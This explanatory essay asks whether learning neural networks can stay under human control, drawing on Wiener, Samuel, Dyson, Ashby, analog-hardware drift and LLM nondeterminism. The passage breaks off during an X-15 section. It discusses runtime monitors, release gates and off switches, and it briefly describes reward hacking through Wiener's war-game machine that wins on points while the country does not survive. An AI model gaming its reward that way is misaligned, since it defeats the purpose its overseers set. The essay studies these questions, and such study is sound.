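# Whether neural networks can be controlled once they adapt in real time

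## The argument that learning machines outrun their programmers

A neural network is a computing system that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers use neural networks to recognise images, fly aircraft, rank social media posts and produce text. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so nobody writes out the network's behaviour by hand. This raises the question of how far the people who build a learning machine control what it does, which is harder to answer when the machine keeps learning after release. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living beings and machines), argued in 1960 that such machines can act before anyone understands what they are doing. In 2019 the historian of technology George Dyson went further, arguing that the machines to worry about will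 have no program at all, and so nothing that a programmer could change.

### Weights, training and use

The basic unit of a network takes several numbers as input, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b (which training also sets), the output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

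A common choice of f returns zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. A network consists of many such units in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A small network may have a few dozen weights, while large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions.

Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight slightly to lower it. It repeats this with further examples, often millions of times. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and the measure of error, and the weights follow from those choices. Anyone with access can print out every weight, but it is hard to tell from the printout what the network will do with an unfamiliar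 input without running it.

A network is deployed after training, when people start to use it for real. A frozen network's weights no longer change after deployment, while online learning keeps changing the weights during use, based on the data the network receives. Many systems fall between the two, with operators who collect data from use, retrain a copy and release the new version days or months later. Even a frozen network can behave differently from one hour to the next, because its output also depends on its context, the text or data it receives at the time of use. A language model will answer the same question differently if the contract in its context is replaced with another, even though its weights are the same.

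### Wiener's argument from delay

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. The article appeared in *Science* in May 1960 and grew out of a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December.

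Wiener conceded that people can perhaps, in principle, come to understand every element of any machine they build. But they may need years or generations to do it, while the machine needs seconds. If they understand the machine only after it has finished its task, their criticism may be accurate but useless. The machine only has to be faster than its makers, not cleverer. Wiener compared the problem to that of a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time he has seen it and reached for the brake.

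An off switch does not solve the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener pointed out that people act by feedback, observing the effect of what they do and adjusting. He compared the operator of a fast machine with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he may still be unable to stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch but not get the information in time to use it.

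Two of Wiener's illustrations show what he meant by "too late". In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and would drown if he had to search his master's library for the spell that stops it. In the second illustration, a bottle factory runs at maximum output until unsaleable bottles bankrupt its owner, who then learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory happens in a thousandth of a second, but the bottles still pile up before the owner learns that they can't be sold. Wiener's general point was that difficulties arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

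Wiener therefore argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they have put into it is the one they want. He imagined a machine that learns to wage nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive. Researchers now call this kind of failure reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward in a way that does not serve the purpose the reward stands for. Wiener's claim was that a good part of the work of controlling a learning machine has to be done before it starts, not that control is impossible.

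### The program that beat its author

Wiener's evidence that learning machines already slipped out of their makers' hands was a program for playing checkers (draughts), the work of Arthur Samuel at IBM. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described how it chose its moves. The program looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards to the best available move on the assumption that the opponent would always reply as damagingly as possible. It could not look ahead to the end of the game. Exploring every path through a game of checkers, Samuel estimated, would take 10²¹ centuries even at three moves per billionth of a second. So everything hung on the scoring, which was a weighted sum:

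score = c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

Each t measures the difference between the two sides on one feature of the board, and each coefficient c sets how much that measurement counts. The coefficients work like the weights in a neural network, although Samuel was explicit that he had not built one. He contrasted his method with what he called the neural-net approach, in which a randomly connected net learns from reward and punishment, and he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off.

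The learning relied on the observation that a score that takes several future moves into account is more reliable than a score for the board as it stands. The program saved its score for each position it met, and one move later compared it with a new score calculated by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, so the terms that had raised it deserved more weight and the terms that had lowered it deserved less. To keep single errors from changing the coefficients directly, Samuel had the program keep a running correlation between the sign of each term and the sign of the error. The program gave the term with the strongest correlation a fixed maximum coefficient and scaled the others to match. If a term's correlation turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign.

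The program could also change which terms it used. Samuel supplied 38, with 16 active at any time and 22 in reserve. After every move, the program marked the active term with the weakest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

For practice the program played against itself as two players, which Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring after each move, which would now be called online learning, while Beta's scoring stayed frozen for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. After Alpha had lost a certain number of times, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end. The program played as Alpha, the version that changed during play, when it faced people.

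The early results kept changing. In a first series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 terms. At least 20 different terms held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed. Samuel also observed oscillations, which he likened to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. He cured them by recomputing each saved score after every change to the coefficients.

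Wiener reported that such machines could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours of machine time. In *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener added that the machine beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, but that Samuel, who was no expert, learned to beat it again with some instruction and practice. The program fared worse against stronger checkers players. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, records a celebrated win in 1962 over Robert Nealey, a player with an inflated reputation who threw away a drawn position. Nealey took the return match with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

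### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified.

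Much of this is true of the checkers program. Samuel set the goal. He calculated the value of a lead in pieces separately from the other terms and did not let the program alter it because, as he explained in 1959, reversing its sign would have produced a program that got better and better at losing. He also supplied all 38 terms, wrote the procedure that revised the coefficients, and could return the program to an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong.

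Yet the phrase about subsidiary intentions supports most of Wiener's argument. The coefficients followed from Samuel's rules, but Samuel did not know them until the program produced them. According to the abstract of his 1959 paper, their correct signs and relative sizes were unknown at the outset. Wiener took up the objection in his book. He accepted that, in one sense, the designer has built in everything the machine later does, but denied that the designer must therefore have foreseen it. A program might begin by weighting command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4 and, after studying its past games, change the ratio to 10:3:2, turning itself into a different machine.

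To prove this, Wiener argued that Samuel could easily have beaten his own program if he had foreseen its habits. That inference is shaky, because a program with fixed scoring can also beat its author by examining more positions than he can, without doing anything unforeseen. The list of twenty different leading terms in 28 games is better evidence for Wiener's conclusion than Samuel's losses to the program. The two men were largely answering different questions. Samuel was right about where the program's purposes came from, and Wiener was right that knowing their source is not the same as knowing what the program will do.

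Samuel never changed his mind about the danger. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments for the editor of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" that events had largely failed to justify. This was a fair judgment of the previous twenty years of computing, but it does not address the argument from delay, which concerns machines that people cannot follow while they run. Few computers of those decades were of that kind.

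### Dyson and the missing program

In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) accepts Samuel's reassurance for the machines Samuel had in mind. Dyson writes that Wiener's warnings came out just as the first stored-program digital computers appeared, and that those computers needed constant supervision by programmers. In his view, people keep control as long as computers need programmers. He asks what happens when digital computing gives way to something else.

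The something else is analog computing, which works with continuous quantities such as voltages and pulse rates where a digital computer works with strings of digits. In an analog system, Dyson argues, the complexity lies in the pattern of connections. There is no code. Brains are his model: nervous systems absorb information from the world, and one of the things they learn is control, first of their own behaviour and then of their surroundings. He sees the same thing coming from two directions, in chips that implement neural networks directly in silicon and in very large digital systems that behave collectively like analog ones. His example of a large system is a traffic map which gives drivers directions in exchange for their speed and position. Before long the map governs the traffic that it was meant to record, and no control room exists anywhere. (The company that runs the map can, however,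 still change the rule by which it proposes routes, or switch it off, and Dyson does not discuss this.)

Most of today's neural networks run on digital chips, and whether they are analog in Dyson's sense is a separate question. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019), a talk with discussion, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis wondered if Dyson was making too much of the contrast between continuous and discrete, and Dyson replied that he definitely was. Hillis then distinguished a machine that stores its procedure apart from its structure from one whose procedure is built into its structure. Dyson's argument about control rests on this second distinction, which fits a learned network fairly well whatever the hardware. The digital code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds. The weights make one network recognise faces and another land aircraft, and they contain no line such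 as "if the runway is wet, brake earlier" that a programmer could find and edit.

Dyson then makes a stronger claim, the third law of his title, that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. Since people can still build what they do not understand, he concludes that "provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that our relation to true AI will rest on faith. He states the law without arguing for it. Even if it is correct, his conclusion does not follow from it alone, because one can prove that a system never does one particular thing without understanding everything else it does. Engineers have proved such limited claims about real networks.

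### What Ashby's law requires

Dyson supports this argument with the law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics that he calls the first law of artificial intelligence. In his paraphrase, any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls, but the actual law is weaker. If his version were true, a learned network with billions of weights would need a controller of similar size, and nobody would understand the controller either.

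The law comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who wrote the textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He imagined regulation as a game played on a table whose rows are the disturbances that may strike a system and whose columns are the regulator's possible responses. Each cell holds the outcome. In the basic version, no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances gives two different results. A small example has four disturbances and two responses.

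| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | a | b |
| Disturbance 2 | b | a |
| Disturbance 3 | c | d |
| Disturbance 4 | d | c |

The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a column. By answering the first two disturbances with responses 1 and 2 it can get outcome a both times, and in the same way it can get outcome c from the other two. It cannot do better than these two outcomes. With r disturbances and c responses, at least one response has to serve for r/c disturbances or more, and all of those lead to different outcomes. The variety of outcomes is therefore at least r/c, the form that *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of notes on the textbook, derives from the same kind of table. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

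V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

A thermostat shows how little this requires. In winter, countless disturbances affect the temperature of a heated room, including gusts of wind, an open door, a kettle, six guests and a burst of sunshine. The thermostat has two responses, heating on and heating off. For the people in the room, anything between 19 and 21 degrees is one outcome, "comfortable". The disturbances therefore fall into two groups, those that would leave the room too cold and those that would leave it too warm, and two responses are enough, provided that the heater is strong enough and the air outside is cooler than the room. If every difference in temperature counted as a different outcome, the law would predict a very large number of outcomes, and indeed no thermostat holds a room at precisely 20 degrees. The thermostat contains no model of the guests or the kettle,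 and is far simpler than what it regulates.

Ashby explained that a regulator working from observed error can never be perfect, because eliminating the error would also eliminate the information the regulator needs. But where small errors do little harm, the regulator can use them to prevent large ones. An adaptive controller also adjusts its own settings during operation to reduce the error it measures, as a thermostat would if it learned how long the room takes to warm up.

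Dyson's reading has company. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version in which the regulator's variety must equal or exceed that of the system it regulates. A fuller entry on the same site, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, says that a strong version of this kind does not hold in general. It ignores buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances, which the two authors put into the formula as a constant K:

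V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

The walls and furniture in the room do this by storing heat. Heylighen and Joslyn's own example is a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment of food and poisons through two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

The law is relevant to machines that learn. A person who can control a machine only with an off switch has two responses, run and stop, which are enough when stopping is harmless but far too few for an aircraft in the air. The law also leaves out timing, since the regulator in the table always responds before the outcome occurs. In Wiener's cases the response comes after the outcome, and having more responses available cannot make up for the delay.

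### The argument in four premises

Wiener and Dyson argue differently, but their cases combine into a single argument against the control of networks that learn in use.

1. Nobody has written the behaviour of a learned network line by line.
2. That behaviour changes after release.
3. It changes faster than people can inspect it.
4. To control a system, people must be able to specify or inspect its behaviour.

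If all four hold, people cannot control such a network.

The first premise is true of practically every neural network, frozen or not. Alone, it poses little threat to control, because people can test a frozen network for as long as they like before they release it. The second premise depends on the system and on what counts as change. Online learning alters the weights, a new context alters only the output, and periodic retraining replaces one frozen network with another. The third premise compares two rates, which have to be measured. A controller that adjusts itself many times a second gives people far less time to check each change than a model retrained every month. This premise concerns the speed of learning, whereas Wiener mainly feared speed of action. His warning therefore also applies to machines that do not learn, since a frozen network that acts in a thousandth of a second leaves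 no time to intervene.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "specify" in the fourth premise. It can mean writing out the behaviour step by step, which the first premise rules out, or writing down a condition that the behaviour has to meet, whatever the steps. "The room stays between 19 and 21 degrees" is such a condition, and nothing in the first three premises prevents anyone from setting one for a learning machine. According to a summary of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby used the term "very large system" for a system that is too big to specify completely and that people must regulate without ever fully knowing it.

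### Four senses of control

"Control" covers at least four activities, and the argument hits some of them much harder than others.

A useful specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough to check. Some purposes, such as "be helpful", are hard to specify this way, while a rule like "stay above 300 metres" is easy to check.

Verifying a system means proving that it meets its specification for every input in a stated range. Testing is weaker because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof about a network holds for the weights it covers, so it may no longer apply once online learning changes them, unless it allows in advance for every change the learning could make.

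Limiting a network means restricting the effects it can have, whatever it computes. Engineers can cap the size of its outputs or how much its weights can change. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler system that checks the network's behavior and overrides it when it is about to cross a limit. Because the monitor acts at machine speed, it partly answers Wiener's objection that humans act too slowly, but its designers still have to choose the right limits.

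Correction means noticing that something has gone wrong and changing, stopping or restoring the system. Delay does the most harm at this stage. Operators who retrain their models can make some corrections earlier by using a release gate, a set of tests that a changed model must pass before it reaches users. The gate can catch only the problems its tests detect, and it does not check changes that happen between releases.

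Samuel's checkers program shows that a programmer can lose some kinds of control over a learning machine and keep others. Samuel had specified the rules, the goal and the value of a piece. He had no proof of how well the program would play, only tests, such as comparing its choices with recorded games by checkers masters. The program considered only legal moves, so no setting of its coefficients could make it play an illegal one. He could also correct it by hand. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of the man who made them, and he was right if the stress is on "completely". Samuel could not foresee the program's play or stop it from beating him at the board, but he kept most of the other kinds of control.

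Four questions bring out such differences between adaptive systems: what changes after release, how fast it changes, what limits people set beforehand, and what happened. In the checkers program, the coefficients changed after every move, and the choice of terms changed too, within limits Samuel had built in. The program lost a run of games and then recovered. Surprisingly, a patient person could have kept up with the changes. Samuel usually allowed the machine about 30 seconds a move, or some 1,200 moves in ten hours of play, and the program frequently printed its twelve leading terms with their correlations. But that person could not have predicted from the printout how the program would play with its new numbers. Wiener's own example therefore supports the first two premises well but the third hardly at all.

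## Analog and digital neural networks

Samuel's checkers program ran on a digital computer, but Dyson's argument is about analog machines. How far it applies to neural networks depends on what "analog" means, and Dyson concedes that there is no precise distinction between analog and digital. He contrasts strings of digits with continuous quantities, and he adds that time moves in steps in digital computing but runs continuously in analog computing. For example, you can find the middle of a road digitally by measuring its width to the nearest centimetre and dividing by two. You can find it by analog means by stretching a string across the road and folding it in half, without writing down a number.

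The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, who developed a mathematical theory of analog networks, distinguishes analog from digital systems more sharply in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003), using three properties. An analog system's variables can take any value in a continuous range. Its behaviour depends on real-valued constants that may be impossible to measure exactly, whereas a programmer can in principle read every constant in a digital program. It also changes smoothly, so it has no instructions of the form "if x is above zero do this, otherwise do that".

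An ordinary network on a digital chip fits this description only partly. A slight change in an input usually changes the output slightly. But each weight is a string of bits. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, and a printout shows it exactly. The statement that neural networks are analog therefore runs together three claims:

- The network computes with continuous quantities, or with numbers fine enough to pass for them.
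- The hardware is analog, so that a physical quantity such as electrical conductance holds each weight.
- A large digital system behaves, as a whole, like an analog one. Dyson's traffic map is an example.

The claim about continuous quantities is roughly true of nearly every network, but it has little bearing on control. A dimmer switch, for example, is continuous and easy to control. The claim about hardware is more interesting because analog weights can change without any learning.

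### Weights that drift

Neural networks built from phase-change memory are literally analog. Each cell contains a tiny amount of material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when its atoms are disordered. A short, strong pulse of current melts part of the material, which then cools too quickly to crystallise. The size of the disordered region sets the cell's conductance, which engineers use as a weight.

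The cell also multiplies the input by the weight. If a voltage represents the input, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, by Ohm's law. Connecting many cells to one output line adds their currents. A grid of cells can therefore compute the weighted sums for a whole layer in one step, without moving weights between memory and processor. Since a conductance cannot be negative, each weight takes two cells, and the chip subtracts one cell's current from the other's.

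After programming, the conductance falls with time:

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here G(t₀) is the conductance at some time t₀ after programming, and the exponent ν depends on the material and on the state of the cell. With ν = 0.05, a millionfold increase in time multiplies the conductance by (10⁶)^(−0.05) = 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. A cell measured one second after programming will therefore have lost about half its conductance eleven and a half days later. Each tenfold increase in time removes 11% of the remaining conductance, whether from the first second to the tenth or from the first day to the tenth.

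In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM measured how drift affects a working network. They trained a 32-layer network to sort small pictures into ten classes, adding random noise to the weights during training so that it would tolerate imprecise cells. They then programmed its 361,722 weights into a prototype chip, read the cells repeatedly over a day, and ran the rest of the network in software using those readings. The network classified 93.75% of the test pictures correctly 25 seconds after programming. Without correction, its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. The cells had an average drift exponent of about 0.06, which implies that they had lost only about a fifth of their conductance since the first measurement. Accuracy still collapsed because the shrunken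 weights weakened the signal at each layer, and too little of it got through.

Most of this damage is easy to repair. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) describes a method that doesn't require reprogramming any cells. Immediately after programming, engineers run some known test inputs and record the total size of the outputs. Later they run the same inputs again, divide the old total by the new one, and multiply every output by the result. If the total has fallen from 100 to 80, they multiply by 1.25. A similar correction, applied layer by layer, kept the accuracy in Joshi and colleagues' experiment above 92.6% for a day.

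One factor cannot correct everything because each weight drifts at a slightly different rate, as *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022) reports. Suppose two cells start with the same conductance but have drift exponents of 0.05 and 0.07. After a millionfold increase in time, they retain 50% and 38% of it. Rescaling to restore their average leaves one about 14% too high and the other about 14% too low. Joshi and colleagues therefore also tried a finer correction. Using 2,600 calibration pictures, they recalculated the average and spread of the signals in every layer and used these to bring the signals back to the range the network had been trained on. This kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day. In a simulated year, accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the single factor.

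### Analog hardware in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to reduce drift by changing the design of the network and the cell itself. In *CiMBA*, Simon, Boybat and colleagues (2025) designed a chip to translate the electrical signal from a portable DNA sequencer into the letters of the genetic code. To check their simulations, they programmed weights into a real phase-change array and followed the drift for a day. A standard network lost more than 7% in accuracy. The loss fell to 4.17% when they moved the first layer, which has only 80 weights, to a digital circuit. A network redesigned for analog hardware lost 1.96%. They note that periodically rewriting the original weights remedies the drift. This matters for control because it means the operator still has an exact digital copy to restore.

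Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, changed the cell. They put a thin conducting film alongside the phase-change material, so that the reading depends less on the unstable disordered region. One version had a median exponent of 0.006. The difference is large over long periods:

| Increase in time since t₀ | Conductance left, ν = 0.05 | Conductance left, ν = 0.006 |
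|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 92% |

The array calculated with more than 5 bits of precision, enough to distinguish 32 levels, while such systems usually reach 3 to 4 bits. However, the measurements come from 64 cells, and the 2019 network needed more than 700,000.

Other kinds of analog memory also change with time. Floating-gate cells store a weight as trapped charge, and *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy* (2026) reports measurements of them 10, 30 and 60 days after programming. The cells that drifted more on average also differed more from one another, and a single correction factor cannot remove those differences. *VeRA+* (2026) simulated up to ten years of drift in resistive memory. Image networks lost more than 80% of their accuracy on a hard set of pictures, while the language model BERT largely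 kept its performance. A small digital correction recovered a substantial part of the loss even for the worst-affected network.

Large language models are harder to move to analog chips. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) reports that off-the-shelf models on such hardware fall short even of the performance expected from 4-bit precision. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) describes another problem for models that write from left to right. A disturbed weight can change one token (a word or part of a word), and the model then bases everything that follows on the wrong token.

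Analog hardware therefore makes control harder, but only somewhat. The same weights programmed into two chips give two slightly different networks, so a test of one chip is weaker evidence about the other. Because the weights drift, a test from last month is also weaker evidence about how the chip behaves today. A proof about the network's behaviour would have to cover a range of values for each weight. But drift follows a known law, slows with age and mainly makes the network less accurate. Engineers can measure it with a few test inputs and reverse it. Drift satisfies the premise that behaviour changes after release, but hardly the premise that behaviour changes faster than people can inspect it.

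### Chips that learn

Dyson expected analog control to arrive partly through neuromorphic chips, whose units exchange brief pulses, or spikes, much as nerve cells do. But some neuromorphic chips are digital, including Intel's Loihi 2, a prominent research chip. Loihi 2 can still change its weights while in use.

Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, describe what they believe is the first system on that chip to learn continually from each example as it arrives. It learns to recognise 40 kinds of household and office objects in video. A separate network, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each video frame into a list of features. The chip compares the list with stored examples, called prototypes. The unit whose prototype is most similar to the input fires first and silences the others, and its label becomes the prediction. The chip stores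 the input as a new prototype if no unit fires within a set time, or if a supervising computer, which has the correct label, signals that the prediction was wrong.

One round of prediction and learning takes 0.33 milliseconds, so the chip can run about 3,000 rounds a second, too fast for anyone to check changes as they happen. But learning only adds entries to a list, because the feature network stays frozen and the chip never alters a prototype after writing it. An engineer can check the list afterwards. After 25 videos of each object, the system was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than a standard method that rehearses old examples, and 6.2 points less accurate than the best method in the comparison.

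Hajizada and colleagues' system is very different from the self-directing analog machines in Dyson's essay. They call continual learning on neuromorphic chips underexplored and note that researchers have tested most such methods only in software simulations. Their system nonetheless shows that learning can be both fast and inspectable if the designers decide in advance what the learning may change.

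### Why a frozen network can give different answers

The language models that most people use run on digital chips. When a model's weights are frozen, the same input and the same sequence of arithmetic operations always give the same scores for the next token. Yet a hosted chatbot may answer the same question differently at different times, even when its weights and context are identical.

The usual reason is sampling. At each step the model calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a short program converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

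pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The operator sets T, the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives them 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the choice is not random, but hosted models still give varying answers.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the last digits.

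Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the variation in the order of addition to the way servers process several users' requests together as a batch. To keep the graphics chip busy, the software divides up its long sums differently for small and large batches. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had blamed the thousands of calculations that the chip carries out in parallel, which may finish in a different order each time. The paper rejects this explanation, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

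The company tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Its researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at the physicist's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new versions were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some optimisation.

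A tiny difference in a nearly continuous quantity could have this effect because the model uses its scores to make a discrete choice between tokens. When two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can determine which scores higher, and the chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one. Choosing the highest score is an "if" instruction, so by Siegelmann's definition the system stops being analog at this step.

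Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the software that generates the answers rounds differently from the software that updates the weights, the updates use slightly wrong probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through a training run without a correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and reports two separate training runs with identical curves.

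Varying answers are therefore not evidence that a model is learning or that its operator has lost control of it. But they make testing less conclusive, because a model that passes a test may fail it when the server is busier. Operators can repeat each test many times or use reproducible arithmetic, which is slower.

### Analog networks beyond Turing machines

Siegelmann's theory gives a more radical reason to think that analog machines are different. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, with unlimited memory and time. Its limits are the limits of every program. Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag studied networks in which each unit's output feeds back into the network at the next step:

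xᵢ(t+1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ)

The x values are the units' outputs, the u values are external inputs, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ returns 0 for negative sums and 1 for sums above 1, and leaves anything in between unchanged.

Siegelmann explains that if all the weights are fractions, these networks are equivalent to Turing machines, and 886 units are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can do more. In polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), they can solve exactly the problems in the class P/poly. These are the problems a Turing machine could solve in polynomial time if an all-knowing adviser gave it one hint for each input length, provided the length of the hints also grows no faster than polynomially.

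The hints are in the weights. For example, if all computer programs were numbered, a weight between 0 and 1 could have an nth binary digit that is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out all these digits. A network with this weight would only have to read them.

Critics object that nobody can build such a weight, because it would need infinitely many correct digits and nobody knows how to find them. Siegelmann replies that the planets follow the exact value of the gravitational constant whether or not people can measure it. She also points out that "linear precision suffices", meaning that over q steps, only a number of digits proportional to q affects the result. But a digital computer that stored those digits would get the same result for a run of that length. A longer run needs more digits, and phase-change cells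 currently provide between three and six bits. Siegelmann suggests that a learning network could acquire the digits as it goes along, but it would then need an environment that supplies uncomputable numbers and a way to record them without error.

Noise can also reduce an analog network's computing power. Siegelmann shows that with some simple kinds of noise, such as an unreliable coin flip, the network remains more powerful than a Turing machine. Richer, continuous noise can make it far weaker than a Turing machine, in some cases reducing it to a machine whose answer depends only on the last few symbols it received. The noise in real analog chips is continuous, so although her theorem about real-valued weights is mathematically sound, it gives no reason to expect a physical chip to exceed the limits of digital computers.

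Even a machine that escaped the limits of digital computation would add little to the problem of control. Turing already proved that no general method can tell, for every ordinary program, whether it will stop. Engineers manage by writing programs they can check and by limiting what other programs can do.

### Large systems that behave as one

Of the three claims, the one about large digital systems has the most serious consequences for control. Dyson made it before his 2019 essay, suggesting in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* (2015) that analog processes may run on top of digital devices, just as the first digital computers ran on vacuum tubes, which are analog components. The flow of bits matters in these systems as the flow of electrons does in a vacuum tube. One of Dyson's examples is Sabre, the airline reservation system, which began as a map of the available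 seats and came to influence where airliners would fly.

For example, suppose a town has two parallel roads, and a traffic map recommends the faster one, updating every five minutes. If most drivers follow it, the recommended road fills up while the other empties. At the next update the map recommends the other road, and the jam moves there. The traffic now swings back and forth in a way that nobody programmed, even though every phone and server is running fixed code and no weight has changed.

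The swing would be the same whether the traffic was described as a continuous flow or counted car by car, so it doesn't matter whether the system counts as analog. The swing comes from the loop between the map and the drivers, and from the five-minute delay. This is much closer to Wiener's worry than to the idea that control disappears along with code. Updating the map more often or dividing the recommendations between the two roads can break the loop, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and that requires measuring the traffic as well as reading the program.

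## The X-15's self-adjusting flight controller

Late corrections can make an aircraft swing back and forth. In the 1960s, the third X-15 rocket plane carried an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96, that used small swings of this kind to set the strength of its own corrections. NASA and the US Air Force flew the three experimental X-15s from 1959 to 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound.

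The MH-96 used a rule that engineers had written out in full, not a neural network. The rule changed only three settings in flight, one each for pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up, the other down) and yaw (nose left or right). A network that learns in flight, like the one NASA later tried in an F-15, changes far more. The MH-96's simplicity makes it a useful test, because its behaviour changed during use faster than a busy pilot could inspect it, yet anyone could read the rule behind the changes. If people still lost control of it, the reason cannot have been that its rule was unreadable.

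### How the controller set its gain

With the MH-96, the position of the pilot's stick set how fast the plane should rotate. A small circuit, the model, converted the stick movement into the smooth response the designers wanted. In pitch, the model completed 63% of a change in the first half second and 86% in the first second. The controller then compared the model's output with the plane's measured rate of rotation:

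surface movement = gain × (desired rate − measured rate)

With a gain of 0.5, for example, an error of 4 degrees per second moves the control surfaces by 2 degrees.

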